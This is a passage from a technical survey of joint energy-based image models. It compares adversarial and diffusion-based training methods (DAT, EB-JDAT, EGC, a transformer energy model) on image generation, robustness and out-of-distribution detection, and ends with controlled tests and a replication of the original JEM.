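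## Training by adversarial search and by diffusion (2021 to 2026)

SADA-JEM classified almost as well as an ordinary network, but adversarial attacks still fooled it easily, and it was tested only on images of 32 by 32 pixels. From 2021, several groups tackled these limits with adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool by attacking it as it learns, or with diffusion, which generates images by removing noise in stages. By 2026, energy models could generate convincing photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, but the few detection tests published with them were less encouraging.

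### What attacks and sampling chains have in common

For each labelled training image, adversarial training looks for a slightly altered image x̃ on which the network does worst, and then trains the network to label it correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \epsilon} -\log p(y \mid \tilde{x})\Bigr]$$

The search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a few gradient steps on the pixels and pulls the image back if it moves further than ε from the original. Energy training also alternates between a search and a correction. SGLD follows the gradient to images with low energy, and the update then raises their energy. But an attack starts from a real image and stays within ε of it, while a JEM chain starts from noise or the buffer and has no such limit.

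The two methods also have similar formulas. If E(x, y) = −f(x)[y] is the energy of an image paired with a label, the cross-entropy is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x, y) - E(x)$$

An attack therefore tends to raise the energy of the correct pair and lower the energy of the image. Suppose the first class is correct and an attack changes the image's logits from 2 and 0 to 1.5 and 2.5. The pair's energy rises from −2 to −1.5, and the image's energy falls from −2.13 to −2.81. Training on the altered image x̃ then minimises LSE(f(x̃)) − f(x̃)[y], which pushes the image's energy back up. JEM's loss is LSE(f(x̂)) − f(x)[y], so adversarial training uses the altered image in place of both JEM's negative sample x̂ and the real image x. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial training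 as a biased form of maximum likelihood training for an energy model.

This helps explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one with an FID of 28.4 on CIFAR-10, better than the original JEM's 38.4, even though the classifier had no generative term. Its energy still need not follow the density of the data, because adversarial training, like ordinary training, does not fix the overall level of the logits.

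Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, changed the search to look for altered images with a high pair energy E(x, y), ignoring the rest of the cross-entropy. This attack alone cut an ordinary Wide ResNet's accuracy to about 0.1%. In a classifier trained on these images, the energy was lowest at the real image and nearly flat around it, whereas in a standard robust classifier the lowest energies lay off to one side. According to figures listed by Yin and colleagues, the full method, JEAT, reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 38.2. It generated images about as well as the original JEM but classified them less accurately.

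Korst and Asadulaev kept SGLD and added adversarial training to the label term of JEM++. In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022), they report more stable training and better images than JEM's, but Yin and colleagues list the method's FID as 41.2, slightly worse than JEM's. The later detection comparisons include neither this method nor JEAT.

Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, replaced SGLD with an adversarial attack. Their network uses no class labels and learns to tell real training images from outside images that the attack has altered to look real. They showed that this teaches the network the region where training images occur, called the support of the data, but not how the density varies within it. Training was stable but needed an explicit penalty on steep gradients.

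### DAT: two adversarial searches in one network

Dual adversarial training (DAT), the method of Yin and colleagues, brings this idea to JEM. The network is a classifier whose energy is −LSE, as before. Each update in the joint stage of training goes as follows:

1. Alter a labelled image, within the distance ε, to make the network's label as wrong as possible, and compute the cross-entropy on the result.
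2. Take an outside image, pick a class at random, and move the image towards a higher logit for that class. The result is the negative sample x̂.
3. Compute a generative loss from x̂ and a real image x.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the network.

The generative loss treats the LSE as the output of a yes-or-no classifier for "real image":

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\log \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}(f(x))) - \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}(f(\hat{x})))\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

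It lowers the energy of real images and raises that of negative samples, as JEM's generative term does, but it weights the two terms by 1 − σ(LSE(f(x))) and σ(LSE(f(x̂))), respectively. A failed sample with an energy of 20 gets a weight of about 0.000000002. In JEM, the same sample would have a weight of 1 and could make training diverge. Negative samples with very low energy, which most need correction, still get nearly full weight.

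The search in step 2 adds no noise, and every step has the same length η:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \frac{\nabla_x E(x, y')}{\|\nabla_x E(x, y')\|_2}$$

where y′ is the randomly chosen class. Searching on the image energy E(x) instead often made training diverge. Yin and colleagues set no limit on the total distance, but the fixed step length implies one. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of 0.1 can move an image by at most 4 units, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise and a photograph are about 21 units apart on this scale, so the standard search has to start from something that already looks like a photograph. For the CIFAR sets, the outside images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet, they are 300,000 photographs from the Open Images collection whose labels don't overlap with ImageNet's classes.

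DAT can also start from noise, taking up to 105 steps of size 0.4. This version reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 12.0.

Training has two stages because of batch normalisation. The first is standard adversarial training with batch normalisation on, though a ready-made robust classifier can replace this stage. The second adds the generative loss and freezes the normalisation statistics. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), explains that freezing helps because the negative samples change throughout training, which makes statistics computed from them drift and so shifts the energy function too. The second stage takes 26 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and about one or less on ImageNet.

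Adversarial training of the label term also stabilises the generative term. If a network's logits hardly change when an image changes slightly, its gradients with respect to the pixels must be small, and Yin and colleagues derive a bound on them. When they used ordinary label training in the second stage on ImageNet, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude.

Robust accuracy in the table is the accuracy on images that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, has altered by a distance of up to 0.5 (CIFAR) or 3.0 (ImageNet).

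| Training set and network | Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Standard adversarial training | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | DAT, 40 steps | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | DAT, 50 steps | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Standard adversarial training | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | DAT, 45 steps | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 |
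| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial training | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, 15 steps | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | DAT, 110 steps | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

The ImageNet images are 256 by 256 pixels, so each has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. On ImageNet, DAT's best FID equals that of VAR-d16, a specialised generator, and is slightly better than the diffusion model LDM-4-G's 3.6. On CIFAR-10, DAT's images are about as good as SADA-JEM's (FID 9.1 against 9.4). DAT's robust accuracy is far higher (75.8% against 31.9%), but SADA-JEM is 3.6 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

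The rise in robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-L, from 33.4% to 56.4%, comes mostly from a change in the type of attack. The first-stage network was trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while the second stage and the test used attacks that limit the total distance from the original image. When both stages and the test used per-pixel limits, DAT scored 57.9% and standard adversarial training 59.4%.

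None of the runs diverged across five random seeds on each of three benchmarks, and the standard deviation of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 points. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs reused existing robust classifiers, so their spread reflects only the second stage of training. Calibration, one of the original JEM's strengths, was mixed. DAT's expected calibration error was lower than that of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (1.7% against 3.4%) but higher on CIFAR-100 (18.4% against 4.2%).

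### Detection with DAT

Yin and colleagues prove what an ideal DAT would learn, with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a search that always finds the lowest energy:

$$E(x) = 0 \ \text{ on the support}, \qquad E(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad f(x)[y] = \log p(y \mid x) \ \text{ on the support}$$

All familiar images then have the same energy, however rare they are, which could help detection as it could in an ideal HDGE. But the optimum only requires other images to have an energy of at least zero, so a house number could have an energy of exactly zero. The support is also fragile, because even slight Gaussian noise in the data would extend it to every possible image.

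The detection experiment compared all the familiar test images with 1,024 unfamiliar ones from each set. In a harder test, an attacker altered each unfamiliar image by a distance of up to 1.0 to make the detector rate it as familiar. One comparison method, RATIO, is adversarial training with an added loss that makes the label probabilities uniform on outside images and their altered versions. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

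| Network and score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Uniform noise | CIFAR-100, attacked | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, confidence | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 0.073 |
| Standard adversarial training, confidence | 0.876 | 0.963 | 0.850 | 0.636 | 0.831 |
| DAT, confidence | 0.871 | 0.961 | 0.892 | 0.648 | 0.833 |
| DAT, density score | 0.848 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| RATIO, confidence | 0.916 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.913 |

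DAT's density score is worse than its confidence score on both sets of photographs, and on SVHN the gap is 0.16. As in the original JEM, the density score is clearly better only on noise. DAT's confidence score is much harder to attack than JEM's, but standard adversarial training gives about the same robustness, so the generative term doesn't explain the improvement.

With other familiar sets, the generative term made the confidence score worse on unaltered images. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.870 to 0.827, and the AUROC on noise fell from 0.786 to 0.402. For ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.924 to 0.881. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DAT did better than standard adversarial training on attacked photographs, but its AUROCs were only 0.515 and 0.582.

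The LSE was a worse detector than confidence, but we can't tell whether the generative term improved the LSE, because the comparison leaves out the energy score of the standard adversarially trained network.

Yang and colleagues suggested that augmentation harms detection. In an ablation relevant to this, Yin and colleagues trained a DAT with the same strong augmentation in both loss terms. Its FID was much worse (15.4 against 9.1), but its confidence score detected photographs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.875 on CIFAR-100 and 0.964 on SVHN. The density score might have been affected differently, but they did not report it for this model.

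The outside images probably make the CIFAR-100 test easier because they come from the collection that contains CIFAR-100, as in outlier fine-tuning of the energy score. Even with these images, DAT's density score reached only 0.848 on CIFAR-100, while SADA-JEM's reached at least 0.90 without them. The version of DAT that starts from noise would give a cleaner test, but the paper has no detection results for it.

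### EB-JDAT: lowering the energy around real images

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, began by comparing the pair energies E(x, y) that different CIFAR-10 classifiers give to clean, altered and generated images. Clean images had nearly the same energies as altered images in adversarially trained networks, and nearly the same energies as generated images in JEMs. The table shows how much an attack raised an image's energy on average, and each classifier's accuracy under attack.

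| Network | Average energy gap, clean to altered | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 10.18 | 0.1% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.3% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.1% |
| TRADES, another adversarial method | 1.01 | 56.1% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.1% |

Across all six networks, those with smaller gaps are more robust. This is partly true by definition, because the pair energy is the negative of the correct class's logit, and a network whose correct logit hardly falls under attack will usually keep the right label. The scale of the logits also differs between networks, so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

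Jiang and colleagues concluded that one model should align all three kinds of image. Their method, EB-JDAT, keeps the SGLD-based generative term and the adversarial label term, and adds

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \epsilon} \bigl(E(\tilde{x}) - E(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

EB-JDAT's inner search takes five steps from a real image towards higher energy, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The update then lowers the altered image's energy towards the original's. DAT's generative search instead starts from images outside the data and moves them towards lower energy, and the update then raises their energy.

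The signs in the EB-JDAT paper's update rules are worth checking before implementing them. The printed rules for the generative term and the new term both use the energy of real images minus that of the searched images. Minimising this difference is right for the generative term, but for the new term it would widen the gap the objective is meant to close.

The best version, built on SADA-JEM, reached 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 66.3% under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.4. (The paper's text gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but its results table lists that figure under a PGD attack.) These attacks limit the change to each pixel, so the result is not comparable with DAT's 75.8%. In the same comparison, SADA-JEM itself had 96.0% accuracy, 29.6% under AutoAttack and an FID of 17.4, so the more robust version has lower accuracy and worse image quality. In the largest test, on 100 ImageNet classes at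 64 by 64 pixels, a version built on JEM++ reached 63.0% accuracy and 32.4% under AutoAttack.

An ablation with the JEM++ version shows where the gains come from:

| Loss terms | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label term only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| With the new energy term | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| With the new term and SGLD | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

Adversarial training alone scored 63.0% in this set-up, above the 55.5% of the best published adversarial method in the comparison, so most of EB-JDAT's lead in robustness comes from something other than its energy terms. SGLD added little, but the new term greatly improved the generated images and prevented a collapse that had ended the first run at epoch 41.

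The EB-JDAT paper reports no detection experiment, and the method's effect on detection is hard to predict. By design, EB-JDAT widens the narrow dip in energy around real photographs that may explain SADA-JEM's good detection. But a change of 8/255 is small compared with the distance between two photographs, so the widening may not reach unfamiliar images.

### Falling noise and EGC

JEM uses the same small amount of noise at every sampling step, and its chains can hardly move between different kinds of image. Suppose the data consist of a single pixel that is always −1 or 1, blurred by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density halfway between the peaks is about 4 × 10⁻²² times the density at a peak, so a chain that starts near one peak will in practice never reach the other. With a standard deviation of 1, the two peaks merge into one, and a chain can move freely.

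Diffusion models make use of this by learning the data at many noise levels. Sampling starts at the highest level, where the density is smooth, and lowers the noise step by step, so the rough layout of an image forms before its details. Training needs no sampling chains. It adds noise of a known size s to a real image and trains the model's slope to point back to the original:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\| -\nabla_x E_s(x + s\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{s} \right\|^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

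The best possible slope is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. This is a form of score matching, but it covers a region around each training image as well as the image itself.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023) built *EGC*, a joint classifier based on this principle. A forward pass on a noisy image gives logits, which determine its label probabilities and energy. A backward pass gives the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels, which they use to remove the noise. They train this gradient by minimising the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of the model's log density and the data's. EGC can keep its normalisation layers, which many earlier energy models had to omit. In principle it also avoids JEM's temperature mismatch, because the loss fixes the actual size of the gradients.

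Yin and colleagues list EGC at 95.9% accuracy and an FID of 3.3 on CIFAR-10, which is better than SADA-JEM at generation and about equal in accuracy. On ImageNet, EGC reached 78.9% accuracy and an FID of 6.1. DAT's best network has a better FID on ImageNet and much higher robust accuracy (56.4% against 13.6%), but EGC classifies unaltered images more accurately. EGC needs 1,000 steps to generate an image, while DAT needs 36.

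EGC does not appear in the detection tables for DAT or the later transformer model, and its training does not guarantee a useful density score. Its energy has a different unknown constant at each noise level, so a detector has to choose one level. At low noise, noisy CIFAR-10 photographs never resemble house numbers, so the loss does not constrain the energy of house-number images. At high noise, the two kinds of image overlap, but the noise hides most of what distinguishes them.

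### A transformer energy model tested on ImageNet

*Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, October 2026) returned to sampling chains with a fixed noise level. Its model, TEM, takes an image and a class as inputs and outputs a single energy, so it has no logits or label term and is not a joint classifier. One could classify an image by comparing its energy under all 1,000 classes, as Du and Mordatch did with ten classes, but the paper reports no classification accuracy.

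TEM doesn't work on pixels. An existing autoencoder compresses each image of 256 by 256 pixels into 4,096 numbers, and a transformer computes energies from these at three depths and adds them up. The negative samples come from 40 Langevin steps, and 99% of the chains continue from a replay buffer. The main loss is

$$E(z^+) - E(z^-) + E(z^+)^2 + E(z^-)^2$$

where z⁺ is a compressed real image and z⁻ a negative sample. Two further terms help. One trains the network so that its sampler reaches low energies while its samples stay diverse. It comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models*, the paper behind ImCD, which also detected textures with an AUROC of 0.88. The other makes TEM's internal features for real images resemble those of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. In a smaller TEM, this lowered the FID from 42.8 to 19.9.

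The largest TEM has an FID of 3.8 on ImageNet, close to DAT's 3.3, and it starts its chains from noise instead of outside photographs. Training took about six days on four H200 GPUs.

The steps are still far from proper Langevin sampling. With a step size of 500 and noise of 0.05, the temperature is 0.05²/1,000, or 0.0000025, a twentieth of JEM's. The squared terms also affect what the energy means. If the network could give each input any energy and only the main loss mattered, the best energy would be

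$$E^*(z) = \frac{q(z) - p(z)}{2\,(p(z) + q(z))}$$

where p is the density of real images and q that of the negative samples. Like the fine-tuned energy score, this depends only on the ratio of the two densities.

To detect unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues used the energy computed without a class label, which the model learns because the label is hidden 15% of the time during training. They used the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set as familiar inputs and took unfamiliar ones from iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and two collections of scenes, Places365 and SUN. They compared the model with three diffusion-type generators, DiT, SiT and SiT-REPA, using each generator's error in removing noise from an image as its detection score. The table gives AUROCs.

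| Model | iNaturalist | Textures | Places365 | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.777 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 0.733 | 0.426 | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| SiT-REPA | 0.780 | 0.438 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| TEM | 0.904 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.717 |

TEM has the highest average score and the highest score on every set except Places365. It does well on iNaturalist, but on the other three sets it ranks the unfamiliar image above the familiar one in about a third of pairs, much as the original JEM did on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

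TEM's training uses no images labelled as unfamiliar, but it does use DINOv2, which learned its features from a far larger collection than ImageNet, and those features might help. Lee and colleagues argue that they don't explain TEM's lead, because SiT-REPA also learned from DINOv2 and detects no better than SiT. That comparison shows only that DINOv2 doesn't help a score based on removing noise. Lee and colleagues don't report the AUROC of a TEM trained without DINOv2, which would test the energy directly. They also leave classifiers out of the comparison, so it doesn't show whether TEM's energy detects unfamiliar images better than the confidence or energy score of an ordinary ImageNet network.

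## Controlled tests and repeat runs of detection (2021 to 2026)

Most detection results for joint models don't isolate the effect of the generative term, because each new model also changed the network, the augmentation or the sampler. Most published AUROCs also come from a single training run. A few groups have since kept more of the set-up fixed or trained the same model more than once.

### What an isolating test would need

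To find out what the generative term does for detection, one would give it an adjustable weight λ and change nothing else:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\bigl[\mathrm{LSE}(f(\hat{x})) - \mathrm{LSE}(f(x))\bigr]$$

When the weight λ on the generative term is 0, the network is an ordinary classifier and the LogSumExp (LSE) of its logits is the energy score. When λ is 1, the network is the original JEM and its LSE is the density score. The network, training images, augmentation, optimiser and number of updates have to be the same at every λ, and the plain classifier can't use batch normalisation, because JEM doesn't. Two plain classifiers in earlier papers had AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.91 on SVHN, so a mismatch between networks could easily hide an effect of the generative term or be mistaken for one.

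Each weight needs several runs, with the same random seeds at every weight so that runs can be compared in pairs. The rule for choosing the final checkpoint must be fixed in advance and must not use unfamiliar images. Otherwise, models that allow more choice have an advantage.

JEM lowers the LSE on negative samples, which are images that the model itself produced. Any improvement in detection might come from lowering the LSE on almost anything that is not a training image. Further runs could test this by replacing the negative samples with random noise. If noise worked equally well, the learned density would not be the reason for the improvement.

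### Three training methods and a plain classifier

In July 2021, Sven Elflein and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, the closest study to this test that also measured detection. They trained energy models in three ways: with SGLD and a replay buffer, with sliced score matching, and with VERA's generator. They compared these with normalizing flows and with the energy score of a plain classifier that had the same architecture as the energy models.

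Elflein and colleagues used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and two tables of measurements, Segment and Sensorless Drive, as familiar data. For each table, they kept one or two classes out of training to use as unfamiliar inputs. They called these classes and the unfamiliar image collections "natural". Their "non-natural" inputs were noise, constant inputs and, for the image models, images whose pixel values they had not rescaled from the 0 to 255 range.

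They measured detection by AUC-PR, with familiar inputs as positives. If the two groups are equal in size and a detector rates every unfamiliar input as more familiar than every familiar one, the AUC-PR is 1 − ln 2, or 0.307. Exactly this value appears several times in the full results, with no spread between runs, so the groups were equal in size in at least those tests, where chance is 0.5.

On average, the energy models beat the classifier's energy score by 62.9% with SGLD, 55.0% with VERA and 36.4% with score matching. Against the flows, the differences were +11.9%, +4.3% and −4.3%, in the same order. The team had suspected that energy models detect unfamiliar inputs better because they can discard irrelevant dimensions of the input, which an invertible flow can't do. Since the energy models did not consistently beat the flows, the team concluded that this ability plays a minor role.

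The table gives the plain average of the AUC-PRs from the full results on natural inputs, over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and three for FashionMNIST.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | Segment | Sensorless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, energy score | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Flow | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| SGLD, no labels | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| SGLD, with labels | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
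| Score matching, no labels | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Score matching, with labels | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| VERA, no labels | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| VERA, with labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the classifier, the flow and the three label-free energy models all average between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than chance. The large lead over the classifier comes mostly from the tabular data and the non-natural inputs, where the classifier's energy score often ranks inputs in almost completely reversed order. Because the classifier scores so low there, the percentage gains over it are large.

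The small lead over the flows also depends on the averaging method. In a plain average over all 20 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, the flows average 0.78, SGLD 0.75, VERA 0.72, score matching 0.62 and the classifier 0.47. These averages support the conclusion that energy models have no consistent advantage over flows, and give even less reason to prefer energy models than the published percentages do.

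The experiments are also small. The image network, with 10 layers and twice the usual width, is much smaller than the original JEM's, and it was trained for 50 epochs. Training with 20 SGLD steps consistently diverged, so the team used 100, but results still varied widely between runs. The label-free SGLD model had an AUC-PR of 0.61 ± 0.25 on SVHN, so it may detect house numbers well or tend to rate them as more familiar than the training images.

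### Adding labels to a density, or a density to labels

In their second experiment, Elflein and colleagues added the label term to each energy model, making each one a JEM. Detection of natural inputs improved by 29.6% on average, and detection of non-natural ones fell by 11.7%. They conclude that labels lead the network to learn features that reflect what an image shows, and that energy models without labels tend to assign high likelihood to any natural image.

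The effect of adding labels varied by dataset. On FashionMNIST, labels improved detection of natural images by 34% to 51%, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10, the changes were −11% with SGLD, +7% with score matching and −1% with VERA. Labels improved detection of CIFAR-100 images under two of the three methods, raising AUC-PR from 0.54 to 0.63 with score matching and from 0.56 to 0.61 with VERA. With SGLD, the method used for the original JEM, AUC-PR stayed at about 0.50. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that labels explain why JEM detected CIFAR-100 better than Du and Mordatch's model.

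The first row of the table can also be compared with the rows for models with labels, to test the effect of adding a generative term to a plain classifier. On CIFAR-10, the generative term does not improve the average, which goes from 0.56 to 0.49, 0.56 or 0.56, depending on the training method. The only large gain on a single collection there is VERA's on CelebA, from 0.64 to 0.85. On FashionMNIST, the average rises from 0.67 to at least 0.92 with every training method, and on the tabular data it rises from 0.33 to at least 0.82.

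This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training because the classifier and the joint models also differed in other ways. The team stopped the classifier's training according to its accuracy, but chose among the energy models by their AUC-PR on held-out unfamiliar data. For FashionMNIST, those data came from two of the three test collections, handwritten digits and Japanese characters. This choice can't explain the whole improvement, because AUC-PR also rose from 0.51 to between 0.85 and 0.98 on the third collection, letters in various fonts, which the team didn't use to choose the models. The learning rates also differed, and the team trained the SGLD models on images with added noise.

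It is less clear that the learned density is responsible. Elflein's master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), finished a month after the workshop paper, compared a JEM with several other detectors on the tabular Segment dataset, using five random seeds. The JEM detected the removed class with an AUC-PR of 0.999, compared with 0.506 for a plain classifier's confidence. A classifier trained with Liu and colleagues' energy penalty, using only uniform random noise as outliers, reached 1.000. At least on this dataset, raising the energy of noise was enough, and the sampling chains added no measurable benefit.

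### Why the density can rise far from the data

Elflein and colleagues found that detection of non-natural inputs got worse as they increased the weight of the label term. They traced this to the density far from the training data, which grew exponentially with distance when the label weight was high.

The shape of a ReLU network explains how this can happen. Multiply an input x by a growing number β, and the network eventually reaches a region where its outputs are linear functions of β:

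$$f(\beta x) = \beta V x + d$$

Here V is a fixed matrix and d is a fixed vector. For large β, the LSE is therefore close to β times the largest slope among the class logits. If the logits of two classes have slopes of 0.5 and −0.2, the LSE rises by about 45 between β = 10 and β = 100, and the density grows by a factor of about e^45. The density grows exponentially like this whenever at least one class has a positive slope. Cross-entropy has no term that prevents this growth, and the generative term prevents it only in regions that its negative samples reach.

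Elflein shows the effect with three clusters of points in a plane. A classifier separates them perfectly, but the density its logits define keeps rising as one moves away from all three. The workshop paper has a more extreme case with CIFAR-10. When the team left the SVHN images of house numbers unscaled, the classifier's energy score had an AUC-PR of 0.307 in every run, which means it rated every SVHN image as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

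The thesis also proves that a small change to the network prevents this. If the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, its features can't be negative, so any that keep changing along a ray must grow. If at least one feature keeps growing, as the proof assumes, and all the weights from the features to the logits are negative, every logit falls without limit and the density goes to zero. The result is of limited use for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and properly scaled images of house numbers don't lie far out along such a ray.

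### Classifier features, bottlenecks and smooth images

Training on a classifier's features gave the largest improvement on CIFAR-10. Elflein and colleagues first trained a classifier, then fitted energy models to the features after its convolutional layers instead of to pixels. The average AUC-PR over the five unfamiliar collections rose to 0.84 with SGLD and to 0.79 with each of the other two methods. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar collection, AUC-PR rose from 0.51–0.56 to 0.77–0.85.

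The method has two stages, so it is not a joint model. The classifier never learns from the density, and the density model works on features that the labels have already shaped. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same kind of improvement with flows. These results suggest that the choice of input representation matters more than the choice between a flow and an energy model. Using features does not solve every case, however. On the unscaled house numbers, two of the three feature-based models had the worst possible AUC-PR of 0.307, and VERA's AUC-PR on noise fell from 1.0 to 0.36.

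The team also inserted a bottleneck after every block to force the network to drop redundant detail. A bottleneck is a layer that compresses the features to a fraction of their size. They report that the bottlenecks improved detection of natural images for all three methods, by 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10.

In the full results, those percentages match the largest gain on any single collection when the bottleneck keeps a tenth of the features, not the average gain. The 20.2% for SGLD, for example, is the rise on CelebA from 0.439 to 0.527. Averaging the relative changes over all five collections, as the paper does for its other experiments, gives about +2% for SGLD, −3% for score matching and +7% for VERA. With a fifth of the features, the setting that the paper's text describes, all three averages are within about 2% of zero. The evidence that narrowing the network helps is therefore very weak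 for photographs. On FashionMNIST, however, bottlenecks improve SGLD by about 40% and VERA by about 8%.

Two further experiments on FashionMNIST tested what affects the density. The team made noise images of varying smoothness by averaging over blocks of pixels. Energy models trained without labels gave higher densities to smoother images, as flows and PixelCNNs do, but a model trained with labels did not. The team then altered clothing pictures to raise the density each model gave them. With the model trained without labels, the pictures became almost indistinguishable from one another, while with the model trained with labels, most remained recognisable as their original class. This is good evidence that labels change what an energy model learns from simple greyscale pictures. The CIFAR-10 results give no sign that the change is large enough to improve detection on photographs.

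### Retraining the original JEM

In August 2026, Knopov published a replication of the 2019 model that used the same 28-layer network, optimiser, replay buffer and noise. Two runs differed only in their random seed, and both used 40 SGLD steps from the start.

Accuracy was close to the published 92.9%, at 92.88% in the better run and 92.45% in the other. The images were somewhat worse, with FIDs of 44.5 and 45.0 instead of 38.4. Knopov suggests that the shorter training may explain part of the gap. The way Grathwohl and colleagues selected the samples they scored may explain another part.

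Both runs diverged, at epochs 116 and 122 of the planned 150. Two more runs with a different sampler diverged at epochs 115 and 132. Training had looked normal until then, and the learning rate was already at its lowest setting. After the first epoch, the largest gradient had never exceeded 32. In the two runs with complete records, it jumped to at least 75,000. The average LSE of the negative samples fell from about 0.3 to about −38, while the average for real images fell only to about −1.

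This pattern fits the explanation that one bad image from the replay buffer sets off the collapse. But Knopov kept no records of individual batches, so the replication can't be used to identify such an image or to show that removing it would have prevented the collapse.

Detection was much less reproducible than accuracy. The table gives the density score's AUROC for SVHN at each checkpoint that Knopov measured.

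| Epoch | Accuracy, first seed | AUROC, first seed | Accuracy, second seed | AUROC, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89.8% | 0.486 | 89.1% | 0.348 |
| 45 | 89.9% | 0.424 | 90.9% | 0.338 |
| 65 | 92.2% | 0.558 | 92.6% | 0.544 |
| 85 | 92.1% | 0.418 | 92.2% | 0.522 |
| 90 | 92.2% | 0.499 | – | – |
| 100 | – | – | 92.4% | 0.556 |
| 105 | 92.9% | 0.568 | 92.4% | 0.580 |
| 115 | 92.5% | 0.497 | – | – |
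| 120 | – | – | 92.5% | 0.608 |

Early in training, both models assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. From epoch 85, detection improved steadily in the second run, while in the first it rose above chance twice and fell back both times. Between epochs 65 and 85 of the first run, AUROC dropped by 0.14 while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points, so accuracy can't be used to tell when detection has failed.

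None of the 14 measurements reaches the 0.67 reported in the original paper. That figure may still be correct for the model that Grathwohl and colleagues trained, because a different seed, a later checkpoint or their manual restarts could explain the difference. But the same recipe gives scores from 0.34 to 0.61 depending on the seed and the epoch, so a 0.1 improvement over JEM on SVHN may be due only to variation between runs.

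Other unfamiliar collections gave steadier results. Knopov measured AUROCs on five collections about ten epochs before each run diverged. The two runs scored 0.568 and 0.606 on SVHN, 0.640 and 0.624 on CIFAR-100, 0.725 and 0.735 on textures, 0.781 and 0.769 on resized LSUN scenes, and 0.786 and 0.790 on iSUN scenes. Their averages were 0.700 and 0.705. An ordinary classifier's energy score did better on all five in Liu and colleagues' experiments, though they used a different network.

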